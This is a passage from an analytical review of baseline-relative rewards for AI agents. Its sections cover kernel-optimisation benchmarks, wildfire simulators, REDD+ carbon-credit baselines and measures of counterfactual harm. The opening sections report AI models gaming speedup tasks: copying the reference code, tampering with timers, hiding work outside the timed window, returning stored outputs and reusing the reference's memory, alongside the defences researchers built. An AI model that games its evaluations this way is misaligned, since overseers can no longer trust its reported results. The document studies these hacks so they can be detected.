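Subtracting the reference's score of 1.3 from every program, including the failures, wouldn't help, since GRPO uses only the differences between scores. The designer has to give a copy the same score as a failure. Baronio and colleagues did this by giving zero to programs that contained PyTorch's own operations or certain constructs used for fallbacks. They also switched to a larger model that found real solutions more often. At first it still copied in part, rewriting the easy operations in a task and leaving the computationally heavy one to PyTorch.

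Models can also disguise a copy. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) describes copying as an easy way to collect reward and gives an example in which the model wrote a new kernel that never ran. Tehrani and colleagues list six types of cheat, most of which use the original operation and add a custom kernel that does no useful work. The kernel may add zeros to the data, for example, or produce a result that the program ignores. Their first defence checks whether the main program refers to a custom kernel. A kernel that adds zeros passes this check, so they then have GPT-5 judge the code.

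Clearer instructions may not be enough to prevent cheating. In a small project published by BlueDot Impact, OpenAI's o3 had to speed up a training script and cheated in all ten runs, even when the instructions forbade copying a reference model. A warning that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced this to three runs in ten.

### What the models attacked

*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the chipmaker NVIDIA, gives the most detailed count of cheating. The researchers ran AI agents on 235 kernel problems and rejected 589 submissions (14.5%) for cheating. The agents were searching for fast programs, not learning from the score, so the count shows what capable models try rather than what this reward taught them.

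| Type of cheat | Submissions | Share of all submissions | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating with less precision than the task required | 259 | 6.4% | correctness check |
| Replacing the functions that measure time | 134 | 3.3% | own running time |
| Hiding work in a queue that the timer missed | 100 | 2.5% | own running time |
| Returning stored outputs | 67 | 1.6% | own running time |
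| Other | 29 | 0.7% | mostly own running time |

Most of the faked results in this research falsely lowered the measured time of the model's own program. These include slightly more than half of the rejected submissions, the cheats in CUDA-L1, and the stored outputs that Luo and colleagues found.

The most common type of cheat in the table exploited the correctness check by using less precise calculations, which really are faster and can have errors small enough to pass. The line between cheating and legitimate optimization is blurry here, because Lin and colleagues allow lower precision in some problems if the results stay within tight limits.

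Another attack on the check reused the reference's output. KernelBench originally ran the reference first, and the new program could then receive memory that still held the reference's answer. A program that calculated only part of the answer, or none of it, could therefore pass. Baronio and colleagues fixed this by running the new program first.

A model can cheat by copying the reference, without tampering with the measurements or the check. The recorded time is accurate and the output is correct, but the model hasn't done the task.

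Slowing the reference would raise the reward as much as faking a fast time, because doubling L0 increases the speedup as much as halving L1. It would directly produce the advantage that the paper mill gained by changing its ordinary behaviour. The model's own program was probably easier to manipulate, since the model writes all of it. Some projects also prevented models from tampering with the reference. Lin and colleagues time it separately from the submitted program, and Luo and colleagues' agents couldn't edit it. The lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence about what would happen in a simulator where the model could alter the reference.

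Models also cheat on general software speedup tasks. Shetty and Jain (2025) found that about 30% of models' solutions were reward hacks, and that 18% of attempts were hacks that passed the correctness tests. Requiring a larger speedup removed many of the hacks, because crude tricks often didn't speed up the code enough.

### The hardware's limit as a reference point

Lin and colleagues also compare each program with the shortest time that the hardware would allow. This limit is the larger of two times:

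- the number of arithmetic operations divided by the number the processor can do per second
- the amount of data to move divided by the amount the memory can move per second.

In an example from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an NVIDIA H100 multiplies two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. The arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds and moving the data takes at least 0.029, so a program with a reported time below 0.138 milliseconds can't be doing the full calculation.

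With T for the new program's time, B for the time of a software baseline and H for the hardware limit, the score is

(B − H) / ((T − H) + (B − H)).

Suppose B is 100 and H is 50. A program that takes 100 scores 0.5, one that takes 75 scores 0.67, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. A program that takes T achieves a share h = (B − T)/(B − H) of the possible saving, and its score equals 1/(2 − h). The score therefore accounts for how much any program could have saved, which a saving divided by L0 does not. In practice, a program's speedup over PyTorch had a correlation of only 0.10 across the benchmark with how close it was to the hardware's limit.

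The limit comes from the problem and the processor's specifications, so a submitted program can't change it. A time below the limit triggers an inspection. But the evaluator still has to measure T, and a faked time that stays above the limit can pass. In the matrix example, a program that took 0.4 milliseconds and reported 0.2 would not trigger an inspection.

The limit can also be wrong. Real processors may slow down to save power or avoid overheating, which makes the limit unreachable. A legitimate shortcut can also beat the limit, because Lin and colleagues' method accounts for the size of the data but not its values. The 64-fold speedup with the diagonal matrix might have looked like cheating if the limit had included every operation in the full multiplication.

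The software baseline still affects the score. If the hardware limit H is 1 and the baseline B is 100, a program that takes 10 scores 0.92, although it is ten times slower than the limit. With a faster baseline of 10, the same program scores 0.5. Lin and colleagues therefore use baselines that AI agents have already optimised, and keep them unpublished. A correct copy of the slow reference would still score more than a failure, so the hardware limit doesn't solve the copying problem.

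*CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar limit for Huawei's processors and gives a program no credit for speed unless the evaluator can trace the work to the model's own kernel. *KernelGuard*, a set of defences for live programming contests, combines hardware limits with fixed rules and a language-model judge. According to *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, the share of hacked submissions fell from 3.45% to 0.37% after the contests adopted these defences. The figures don't separate the effect of the hardware limits from that of the other checks.

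Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *RealisticTritonBench*, put each new kernel into the AI software it was meant for and measure the speed and accuracy of the whole system. Hidden or skipped work is harder to pass off as a gain, because the system has to wait for the kernel's results and use them. The average speedup was only about 1×, which means almost no improvement. Testing the whole system takes more resources than timing a kernel alone, but it measures something much closer to what the designer wants.

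### The same openings in a disaster simulator

In a simulated disaster, software also produces both runs, counts the losses and compares them. An agent that can write or run code might be able to access all of that software. An agent that can only move or dig has fewer ways to cheat, though it can still exploit mistakes in how the simulator counts losses. The table gives some hypothetical equivalents for a wildfire.

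| Target | Kernel task | Wildfire simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own result | work continues after the clock stops | cells burn after the count stops |
| Agent's own result | the program solves a smaller problem | the wind is weaker in the agent's run only |
| Reference result | the reference runs more slowly | the fuel is drier in the idle run only |
| Validity check | less precise arithmetic passes | a coarser fire model passes as the same scenario |

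The designer can run the idle simulation first, in a separate process, and save L0 where the agent can't change it. SimHarness already finishes its idle run before the agent's first action. A separate program can recount L1 from the final map and confirm that both runs used the same scenario. If the scenario fixes all the random events, L0 should be identical for every agent tested on it, so any change is a sign of tampering or a bug.

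Physical limits also help detect false results. If a ground robot needs 60 steps to reach the fire and 300 cells burn in that time, a reported loss of 50 cells must be wrong. Changing the scenarios between tests also makes stored answers less useful, which protecting the files alone wouldn't do.

In the firefighting simulation, an agent copies the reference run by doing nothing. The normalised saving gives an idle agent zero, but an agent that digs badly can score below zero, so training may still favour idleness when nearly every attempt to help does harm. The designer can't ban idleness the way the kernel researchers could ban copying, because doing nothing is the right choice when a fire is about to go out by itself.

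## What if the simulated baseline is wrong?

For a real fire that somebody has fought, L0 is always an estimate, and the effect of an error in it depends on where L1 comes from. In training, the same simulator normally produces both runs, but in a field evaluation, someone compares a measured L1 with a simulated L0.

Suppose a real fire would burn 100 cells if no one fought it, but the simulator predicts 150. An agent that does nothing would then score (150 − 100)/150, or 0.33. In training it would score 0, because its own run would also be simulated and would burn 150 cells.

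### Which errors cancel

Let e₀ and e₁ be the errors in the simulated L0 and L1. The simulated saving is

(L0 + e₀) − (L1 + e₁) = (L0 − L1) + (e₀ − e₁).

The saving in cells is therefore right if both runs are wrong by the same number of cells, and the normalised saving is right if both are wrong by the same factor. For example, the agent might really hold the 100-cell fire to 40 cells. If the simulator makes every fire 50% larger, the two runs burn 150 and 60 cells. The normalised saving is still 60%, but the saving in cells rises from 60 to 90.

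Many errors affect the two runs differently. Suppose a crew needs two hours to dig a line one kilometre ahead of a fire. If the simulated fire moves at 0.4 kilometres an hour, it arrives after two and a half hours and stops at the line. If the real fire moves at 0.8, it arrives before the crew finishes. The simulated L0 and L1 are then both too low, L1 by much more. If the simulator overestimates how well firelines hold, the error affects only the agent's run, and the agent would learn to rely on lines that fail.

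In the field, L1 is a measurement, so no matching error cancels e₀. If the simulated L0 is too high by a fraction ε and the true normalised saving is s, the agent scores

(s + ε)/(1 + ε).

| True saving | Score if L0 is 50% too low | Score if L0 is 50% too high |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −100% | 33% |
| 60% | 20% | 73% |
| 90% | 80% | 93% |

Overestimating the baseline L0 raises the scores of the weakest agents most and narrows the gaps between agents. An underestimate changes the score more than an overestimate of the same size, because it also shrinks the denominator. Suppose an idle agent faces many fires of equal size, and L0 is 50% too high for half of them and 50% too low for the other half. The agent's average saving in cells is zero, as it should be, but its average normalised saving is −33%.

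Errors in the baseline especially distort the scores of plans that save little. If a plan really saves 4% of the endangered area and L0 is 5% too high, the score is 8.6%, more than double the true figure.

A wrong L0 can change how agents rank on normalised savings averaged over several fires, because the errors alter each fire's weight in the average. It doesn't change how they rank on a single fire.

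### Checking a wildfire model

Tapley and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of SimFire's Rothermel equations varies with fuel, terrain and weather. The equations describe fire spreading along the ground. Operational systems add separate models for fire in the treetops and for embers that start new fires ahead of the front, but Tapley and colleagues mention neither in their description of SimFire. A simulator without embers would make firelines look more effective than they are, because embers can cross them.

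The largest test of such models here is *Performance of operational fire spread models in California* (Cardil), which compares predictions with 1,853 fires from 2019 to 2021. The predicted speed was wrong by 47% on average. The error was 26% in shrubs and about 67% in timber, where the models mostly underestimated speed. They tended to predict too fast a fire in high winds and too slow a fire in light ones. The simulations ran automatically on forecast weather, without the adjustments analysts usually make by hand. Cardil considers them accurate enough to assess new fires in real time.

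A baseline loss is harder to predict than a fire's speed, because it is an area. If a fire keeps its shape, its area grows with the square of its speed. A simulated fire that is 47% too fast covers 2.2 times the true area in the same time, and one that is 47% too slow covers only 28% of it. An idle agent would score 0.54 against the first baseline and −2.56 against the second. Cardil's test also covers at most the first eight hours of each fire, while L0 depends on the whole fire. Crews had probably started fighting many of these fires within those hours.

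MITRE built a dataset to check its own simulator. *BurnMD* (Dotter, Schambach and colleagues) describes 308 fires in the western United States from 2018 to 2021, each between 6,400 and 64,000 acres, with maps of the fire's growth and the firelines. Crews were fighting these fires, so we can use the records to check whether a simulator reproduces a fire with firelines, but they contain no observed L0.

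They also leave out much of what the crews did. The original records give only a finishing time for each fireline, so Dotter and colleagues worked backwards from standard digging rates, assuming a 20-person crew or a common type of bulldozer. They had no practical way to verify where aircraft dropped water. If a simulated fire grows larger than the real one, the model may be too fast, or it may be missing a water drop that slowed the real fire. In the second case, slowing the model to match the record would make L0 too low. The dataset also concentrates on fires that had escaped containment, so it provides little evidence about fires that crews stopped early, where fighting them may have made the most difference.

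Tapley and colleagues left the comparison of SimFire with these 308 fires to future work. MITRE says it needed the dataset partly to confirm that its simulator portrayed real fires accurately, but the two papers on its project page don't report such a test. No one seems to have published a validation of SimFire against real fires. Such a test might have exposed the error in the fire-spread calculation that MITRE corrected in 2024.

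### Picking the best scores

Even baselines that are right on average overstate savings once someone picks the highest scores. In an invented example, four agents each work at a different site. Each site would lose 100 cells without help, and each agent reduces the loss to 80, so every true saving is 20%.

| Site | Simulated L0 | Real L1 | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 80 | −33% |
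| B | 90 | 80 | 11% |
| C | 110 | 80 | 27% |
| D | 140 | 80 | 43% |

The simulated baselines average 100, which is correct. But a buyer who picks the two sites with the best scores gets C and D, whose reported savings average 35% and whose simulated baselines average 125.

How far to discount a high score depends on how much the agents really differ. If true savings and baseline errors are independent and normally distributed, the share of a site's lead over the average that is likely to be real is

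Var(true saving) / (Var(true saving) + Var(baseline error)).

If actual savings have a standard deviation of 10 cells and the errors have one of 20, actual savings account for 100/500, or 20%, of the variance in reported savings. A site that reports saving 50 cells more than the average has probably saved only about 10 more.

This overstatement happens when each agent or site has its own baseline, or when a developer tries several simulators and reports the most favourable result. It can't happen when all the agents fight the same fire and share one baseline. Nobody has to inflate a baseline deliberately, although that would make the overstatement worse.

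### Carbon credits for protecting forests

Forest-carbon projects provide the best measurements of this problem. *REDD+* projects (short for "reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation") earn carbon credits for the emissions they prevent. L1 is the deforestation observed in the project area, mostly by satellite. L0 is a forecast. The first generation of projects based it on past deforestation in a *reference area* they chose themselves, and typically kept the same forecast for ten years.

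Researchers can check these forecasts against similar forests that had no project. *Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation* (West, Alford-Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2020 study of the Brazilian Amazon, led by West, in which only one of 12 project baselines followed a trend consistent with such control areas. National policy had sharply cut deforestation in Brazil after 2004, but the baselines relied on the higher rates of earlier years. The projects were therefore probably claiming credit for some of the reduction that government policy had achieved.

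West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, extended the comparison to 27 projects in six countries. For each site they built a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of unprotected areas whose combined deforestation matched the site's before the project began. They then measured deforestation in those areas after the project began. Only six of the 26 sites with usable controls showed signs of reduced deforestation. In Peru, where the results were best, the projects prevented an estimated 686 or 1,269 hectares of deforestation a year on average, depending on the choice of controls. Their baselines had forecast a loss of 3,661 hectares a year.

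Eighteen projects published enough data to compare credits. Their forecasts implied 89 million credits by 2020, but comparison with the control areas justified about 5.5 million, or 6% of that total.

### Criticisms and replies

*Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* (Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues, 2023) called for West and colleagues to retract or heavily revise their study. The critics' arguments deserve an answer, even though several of them worked for the forest-mapping company Space Intelligence and one sat on an advisory group at Verra, which certified the projects.

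One argument concerns the satellite map. If it detects a share d of real deforestation and wrongly marks a share f of intact forest as cleared, and does so equally in project and control areas of the same size, then

measured difference = true difference × (d − f).

In one study of drier African countries, d was 0.19 and f was 0.08, so the map would show only 11% of a real saving. For wet tropical forests, the map's creators reported a d of 0.83 and an f of 0.002, so it would show 83%.

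Mitchard and colleagues also found control areas that poorly matched the projects. One rainforest project in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had four control areas, three of them mostly savanna. In their replication, 24 of 30 sites failed at least one of two stricter tests of whether the controls tracked the project's earlier deforestation, and removing a single filter reversed the result at seven sites.

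Mitchard and colleagues also found errors in the arithmetic. West and colleagues had compared savings with the 89 million credits that the projects forecast, not the 65 million that they actually received. Correcting this and a second error raised the share of credits backed by real savings from 6.1% to 9.8%. That is still very low, though Mitchard and colleagues argue that the other flaws also hid real savings.

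These objections make the results for individual projects unreliable, but later studies with other maps and matching methods also found large overstatements. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six evaluations of 44 projects. West is a co-author, and two of the six evaluations are his. The paper found that 36 projects had reduced deforestation, 12 of them by a statistically significant amount. Together, though, the projects had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5).

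They also tested the claim that public satellite maps miss deforestation. In 36 project areas, a public map showed a median loss of 0.26% a year, compared with 0.17% in the projects' own measurements. This test is only a partial reply to Mitchard and colleagues, because it used a different map from the one they criticised, and the projects hadn't published deforestation rates for their reference areas. But evaluations that used the same map as this test also found too many credits.

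Another possibility is that projects chose forests facing local threats that researchers can't see in their data. Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, calculated how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to explain the inflated claims. The 23 projects they studied claimed 3.9 times the estimated saving, although five claimed too little. A hidden factor as strong as travel time to the nearest town, the strongest factor in their data, would still leave 13 projects with inflated claims, and one twice as strong would leave eight. So a very strong hidden factor could explain much of the gap, but nobody has identified one.

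Estimates of the share of credits backed by real savings range from about 6% to 26%. Part of the difference comes from how researchers average. Swinfield and colleagues found that projects overstated their savings by a factor of 4.1 on average, while the factor for all credits together was 10.7. Without the nine projects that issued the most credits, the overall factor falls to about 4.0. Selection would produce this pattern, because projects receive credits in proportion to the savings they claim, so the most inflated baselines yield the most credits.

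### Why the forecasts were too high, and what changed

Swinfield and colleagues traced the sources of the excess for 17 projects. The projects claimed to have prevented the loss of 0.95% of their forest a year, but matched controls supported only 0.18%. About 57% of the gap came from using reference areas that were easier to reach and less forested than the projects, and about 78% came from forecasting models. The shares add up to more than 100% because differences between satellite maps reduced the gap. The researchers stress that the split is uncertain, but weak forecasts are not surprising. West, Alford-Jones and colleagues cite a check of nine projects in which the best forecasting model scored only 11.7% for accuracy on past deforestation, and three scored under 1%.

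Newer rules remove some of this freedom. Under Verra's method VM0048 and a separate standard, ART TREES, independent data providers calculate the baseline as the average deforestation rate across a whole region over the previous five or six years. Verra also shortened the crediting period from ten years to six, according to Calyx Global's *The REDD controversy*.

These baselines are still forecasts. Swinfield and colleagues report that deforestation in regions outside such schemes has differed from this type of prediction by as much as 100%. The errors wouldn't cause a systematic bias if regions joined at random, but a government has more reason to join when it expects deforestation to fall anyway, so the baselines of the regions that join would again tend to be too high. VM0048 also still allows forecasting models to set the baselines of individual projects within a region.

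Swinfield and colleagues want certifiers to calculate L0 afterwards from matched controls. This wouldn't delay the credits, since certifiers already wait to measure L1, but a project couldn't know in advance how many it would earn. As of April 2026, this approach was being adopted in methods for tree planting and improved forest management, but not for avoided deforestation.

### Alternatives to a single simulation

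A randomised trial is the most reliable way to find out what happens without intervention. It assigns help to sites at random and uses the average loss at the untreated sites to estimate the average loss without help. It doesn't reveal L0 for any single fire. If losses have a standard deviation of 1,000 cells, estimating the average saving with a standard error of 100 cells takes 200 treated fires and 200 untreated ones. Few fire services would let 200 fires burn for this purpose. An electricity company could run a similar trial much more easily by leaving out a random group of customers each time it asks for reductions in use.

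Matched controls are cheaper because researchers can often use existing data, but the matching can miss important differences. West, Wunder and colleagues add that good matches may not exist, that someone could damage the control areas to make a project look better, and that a long project may outlast its controls. Projects can drive loggers into the control areas, which overstates the saving. For wildfires, the available controls would be fires that agencies chose not to fight. These are probably less dangerous, so the estimated L0 would be too low.

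An evaluator who has to rely on simulation can use several simulators. If the real L1 is 80 cells and three simulators predict baselines of 90, 110 and 150, the estimated saving is between 11% and 47%. The evaluator can include detailed simulators that Çakır and colleagues consider too slow for training, such as FARSITE and ELMFIRE, because evaluation needs far fewer runs. The range may still be too narrow, because many fire simulators share the Rothermel equations and could all be wrong in the same direction. The evaluator can also rerun the idle simulation after the fire with the actual weather, which removes errors in the forecast but not in the fire model.

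Reporting L1 and the simulated L0 beside the score takes almost no extra work. A score of 0.33 alone sounds like a success, but readers who also see "100 cells burned, 150 predicted" can tell how much the score depends on the prediction. If a better model later estimates L0 at 100, anyone can recalculate the saving as zero.

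## Is doing better than nothing good enough?

A positive score means only that the agent did better than the idle run on the losses the designer counted. The result could still be bad, or good for only some of those affected.

### Four ways to score 40%

In the opening example, a fire burns 2,000 cells if nobody fights it and 1,200 if the agent does, so the agent scores 40%. The agent could get the same score in any of the following invented situations.

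The remaining loss may be unacceptable. The 1,200 burned cells could include a town's whole water catchment, and in a fire a hundred times as large, a score of 40% would mean 120,000 burned cells.

A competent alternative might have done far better than the agent. An experienced crew that used the same equipment and held the fire to 400 cells would have scored 80%. Sending the agent instead of this crew means 800 more cells burn, which is as many as the agent saves compared with sending nobody.

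The agent may have done damage that the loss omits or underweights. Suppose the agent steers the fire away from the forest and into ten cells of houses that the unopposed fire would have missed. The fire still burns 1,200 cells in total. But if a cell of houses counted as much as 100 cells of forest, the loss would be 1,190 + 1,000 = 2,190, and the score would be −9.5%.

The gains and losses may also fall on different people. Suppose the unopposed fire would burn 1,500 cells belonging to an eastern village and 500 belonging to a western one. The agent turns the fire west, so the eastern village loses 100 cells and the western village loses 1,100. The net saving of 800 cells is the 1,400 saved for the eastern village minus the additional 600 lost by the western one.

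The designer can publish L1 beside the score to show a large remaining loss, and can redefine the loss to include the houses. The designer needs another reference point to find out about the experienced crew, and a separate comparison for each village to find out about the western one.

### Other reference points

The table compares the agent's loss of 1,200 cells with four invented reference points on a 10,000-cell map.

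| Reference point | Loss | Agent's result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst achievable result | 10,000 | 8,800 fewer | How far is the agent from doing as much damage as possible? |
| Nobody fights the fire | 2,000 | 800 fewer | Does the agent achieve anything? |
| Current practice | 1,500 | 300 fewer | Should the agent replace the usual crew? |
| Best achievable result | 200 | 1,000 more | How much could a better agent still gain? |

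"No agent at all" can mean either of the middle two, because outside a simulator the fire service would send its usual crew.

Two reference points give a scale, as in the L2RPN contest, which put doing nothing at 0. If the idle run is 0% and the best achievable result is 100%, the agent scores 800/1,800, or 44%. If the worst achievable result is 0% instead, the agent scores 8,800/9,800, or 90%, but doing nothing would score 82%. The best result is a more useful reference, but for a whole wildfire it may be very hard to calculate.

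Some researchers set zero at the score of an agent that acts at random. How much harm such an agent does depends on the environment. A firefighting robot moving at random would do little damage, while a car steered at random on a highway would soon crash.

### When is a bad result a catastrophe?

A score below zero means the agent made things worse, but it doesn't measure how much that matters. Doubling a 40-cell fire scores −100%, and so does doubling a fire that then destroys a city. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, proposes a scale for such results, intended for very powerful AI systems.

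The scale starts at the *baseline value*, which is how well things would go, by the designer's preferences, if nobody deployed the agent and people carried on as before. An agent that falls below this value has done more harm than good. The harm need not be catastrophic, since a robot that knocks over a vase also falls below it.

The *orthogonal value*, at the other end of the scale, is how well things would go if events were unrelated to what people want. Formally, these events must be statistically independent of the designer's preferences and follow the simplest probability distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe.

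Write V for the agent's expected performance, B for the baseline value and O for the orthogonal value. The performance is *η-catastrophic* (η is the Greek letter eta) if

V ≤ B − η(B − O), with η between 0 and 1.

At η = 1, the agent has undone everything that made the world better for people than an arbitrary world, and at η = 0.5 it has undone half of that.

Marklund and colleagues calculate both values for a 48 × 48 grid that wraps around at the edges. The state of the world is a position on this grid. The reward is close to 1 near a randomly chosen best square, close to −1 near a randomly chosen worst square and about 0 far from both.

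Past human effort has already brought the world fairly close to the best square. If nobody deploys the agent, people move the world one square closer with probability 0.8 at each step. The discount factor is 0.9, so the return can't exceed 10. Staying at the starting position forever would be worth about 4.1 on average, and the expected further progress adds about 3.7, so the baseline value is about 7.8.

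The orthogonal value is 0 because a course of events independent of the designer's preferences is as likely to pass near the worst square as near the best one, so the expected rewards cancel.

An agent with an expected return of 3.9 would therefore be 0.5-catastrophic. One that kept the world as it found it would get 4.1 and be about 0.47-catastrophic, even though it destroyed nothing. Under this definition, losing future progress counts the same as losing past progress, and some readers may not want to call both a catastrophe.

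A gridworld can't show that a drop to the orthogonal value would seem catastrophic, so the paper also considers the building game Minecraft. In its example, people have spent a long time building a city, and the designer is horrified by buildings shaped like spiders. A program that fills the world with random blocks needs only about 12 symbols. A program that short almost certainly can't describe a fine city or a city of giant spiders. The orthogonal value is therefore about as bad as losing the city, but far better than the worst possible world.

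The paper rejects the worst case as a reference because only a capable and malicious agent would produce it. The usual worry about AI is that a system does damage as a by-product of pursuing some other goal, much as people who clear a rainforest harm the animals without setting out to. The paper also rejects the best case, because an agent can fall well short of it and still do a lot of good.

The definition makes sense only if the baseline value is higher than the orthogonal value, which would be false in a world that people were steadily making worse. The simplest distribution also depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the shortest program describes the perfect city. Marklund and colleagues regard such languages as pathological, but they have no general proof that ordinary languages avoid this problem. Finally, the scale ends at η = 1, so an indifferent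 agent and a malicious one get the same maximum degree.

Finally, V is an average that the designer works out in advance, over everything they are unsure about. It measures how good a way of building agents is, not what one agent did on one occasion, so V can be good even if some of the possible outcomes are terrible.

### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) instead compare outcomes case by case. Their example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, who turn out to be allergic to it. The table shows the outcomes for 100 patients, assuming the allergy is equally common among those who would have recovered without treatment and those who would not.

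| Without treatment | With treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dies | survives | 30 | 40 |
| dies | dies | 20 | 10 |
| survives | survives | 50 | 40 |
| survives | dies | 0 | 10 |

Both treatments reduce deaths from 50 to 20, a normalised saving of 60%. Any measure of average saving is the same for both, even though treatment 2 kills ten people who would have recovered without it.

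The *counterfactual harm* of an action is the average amount by which it leaves people worse off than a *default action* would have, counting only the cases in which they are worse off. The *benefit* is the same for the cases in which they are better off. In terms of losses,

harm = average of max(0, L1 − L0)

benefit = average of max(0, L0 − L1).

The average saving is the benefit minus the harm, which is 0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2. To make an agent avoid harm, Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from its ordinary score, so treatment 1 scores higher whenever λ is above zero.

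They also prove that, under mild conditions, no score based only on outcomes can do this reliably. For any such score, some change in the actions' effects would make the agent choose a needlessly harmful action, even if it retrained afterward.

In the main application, a statistical model predicts how patients respond to different doses of the antipsychotic aripiprazole. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 milligrams a day. According to the model, a lower dose would halve the harm and reduce the effect by 0.2%, and a still lower one would cut the harm by 90% and reduce the effect by 2%.

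Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. A randomised trial of either treatment would show 80% survival with treatment and 50% without it, so trials couldn't distinguish the two treatments. The 20 patients who died could all have been people who would have died without treatment too, or all people who would have recovered without it. *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (2025) stresses that even a perfect trial gives only bounds like these on how many patients a treatment harms.

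A simulator can do better because it can replay the same fire with and without the agent. A designer who already has these paired runs can calculate the harm with almost no extra computation by averaging the negative savings separately.

### Objections to counterfactual harm

Whether doing better than nothing is good enough depends on the default action used for comparison. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a self-driving car that swerves into a safety fence to avoid a stationary vehicle, injuring its driver, Bob. If the car had done nothing, the collision would have injured him more. Bob says that if the car had alerted him, he could have steered around the obstacle. Suppose that no injury has a value of 1, the injury from the fence 0.5 and the injury from the collision 0. If the default is to do nothing, the car caused no harm and provided a benefit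 of 0.5. If the default is to alert Bob, and he could in fact have avoided the obstacle, the car caused a harm of 0.5.

The default action can never count as harmful, because it can't be worse than itself. Beckers and colleagues object to this, giving the example of a doctor who follows standard practice and gives a patient a drug that causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction. The doctor has clearly harmed the patient, but if standard practice is the default, the measured harm is zero. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, not a judgement about what the doctor ought to do. Someone who asks whether the drug was harmful would naturally compare giving it with giving no drug.

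Beckers and colleagues prefer a *default utility*, the level of well-being a person can reasonably expect. A waiter who gets no tip falls below this level in America, but not in a country without tipping. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), they measure harm as how far a person's well-being falls below either the default or the level another action would have brought about, whichever level is lower. This handles the doctor case, but people still have to agree on a default.

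Another objection is that a simple comparison misses damage that would have happened anyway. In an example that Beckers and colleagues discuss, a man dies of a heart attack just before a cannonball that would have killed him hits his body. He would have died without the heart attack, so by a simple comparison the heart attack did him no harm. Similarly, if an agent lights a backfire that destroys a barn an hour before the wildfire would have reached it, the backfire counts as harmless.

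Richens and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. The *total harm* is zero, because the owner would have lost the barn either way. To find the *direct harm*, they remove only the backfire and keep the wildfire as it actually happened, when it never burned the barn. The barn then survives, so the direct harm is one barn. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets the modeller tailor the answer by choosing which causes to hold fixed. That seems a fair criticism if the modeller chooses after the damage, but a designer can choose beforehand. For a firefighting reward, the total harm is usually the more useful figure, while the direct harm matters more to an insurer.

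Some statisticians reject this approach as a guide to treatment. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call it "dangerously misguided". *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023), by Sarvet and Stensrud, points out that when the outcome is death, a policy chosen this way will generally lead to more deaths.

Suppose an improved treatment 2 kills 15 patients in 100, so 85 survive, and half of the 15 would have recovered without treatment. If λ is 1, treatment 2 scores 85 − 7.5 = 77.5 and treatment 1 scores 80. The rule chooses treatment 1, and five more patients in every hundred die. A harm penalty can change the decision only by breaking a tie or producing a worse average outcome. Whether a worse average is worth accepting is a moral question. Accepting it seems easier to defend for patients than for trees, because the loss of a tree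 is the same whoever is responsible.

Mueller and Pearl object that a rational decision-maker shouldn't leave out counterfactual reasoning. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, answer that in uncontroversial cases, people will make the same decisions whether or not they use counterfactuals.

*Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* warns that comparing options in pairs can also produce a cycle, in which each option loses to another. The table gives an invented example with three equally common types of patient. Higher numbers are better.

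| Type of patient | Drug X | Drug Y | Drug Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Switching everyone from X to Y makes two of the three types of patient worse off. So does switching from Y to Z, and so does switching from Z back to X. A doctor who tried to harm as few people as possible would always find another drug preferable to the current one, although the average result is the same for all three. Comparing every drug with one fixed default avoids this cycle, but then the choice of default matters again.

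### Harm as a constraint in training

Engineers often train an agent under a constraint, such as not hitting anything, and let the algorithm raise the penalty until the violations stop. If some collisions are unavoidable, the penalty keeps rising and disrupts learning. *Do No Harm* (Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker, 2024) penalises an agent only to the extent that it does worse than a safe default policy would have done from the same state, with the same random events. The default policy brakes as hard as it can, which is much safer for a moving vehicle than doing nothing.

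They tested this on a simulated rover that drives around a U-shaped track with uncertain grip, and on a truck that has to park its trailer. The default policy couldn't avoid a violation from half of the rover's starting positions and 22% of the truck's. The table shows how often agents reached the goal safely from the other positions, and how often they did harm compared with the default.

| Constraint on violations | Rover: success | Rover: harm | Truck: success | Truck: harm |
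|---|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than the default on average over all starts | 96% | 6% | 79% | 23% |
| No worse than the default on average from each state | 97% | 5% | 90% | 14% |
| No harm, measured by its size | 96% | 5% | 93% | 11% |
| No harm, measured by its probability | 99% | 2% | 93% | 17% |

An average over all starts lets an agent offset new crashes in easy situations by avoiding some in hard ones, which probably explains the poor result for the truck. An average from each state still lets lucky outcomes offset unlucky ones. In each task, one of the two harm constraints had the lowest rate of harm and the highest success rate of the ten methods Vaskov and colleagues tried, but it was a different one in each task, and the differences on the rover were small.

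The extra simulations increased training time by 5% for the rover and 25% for the truck. They could add far more time in a slow simulator, or when the harm takes a long time to appear. Both tests used a single agent and a hand-designed default policy.

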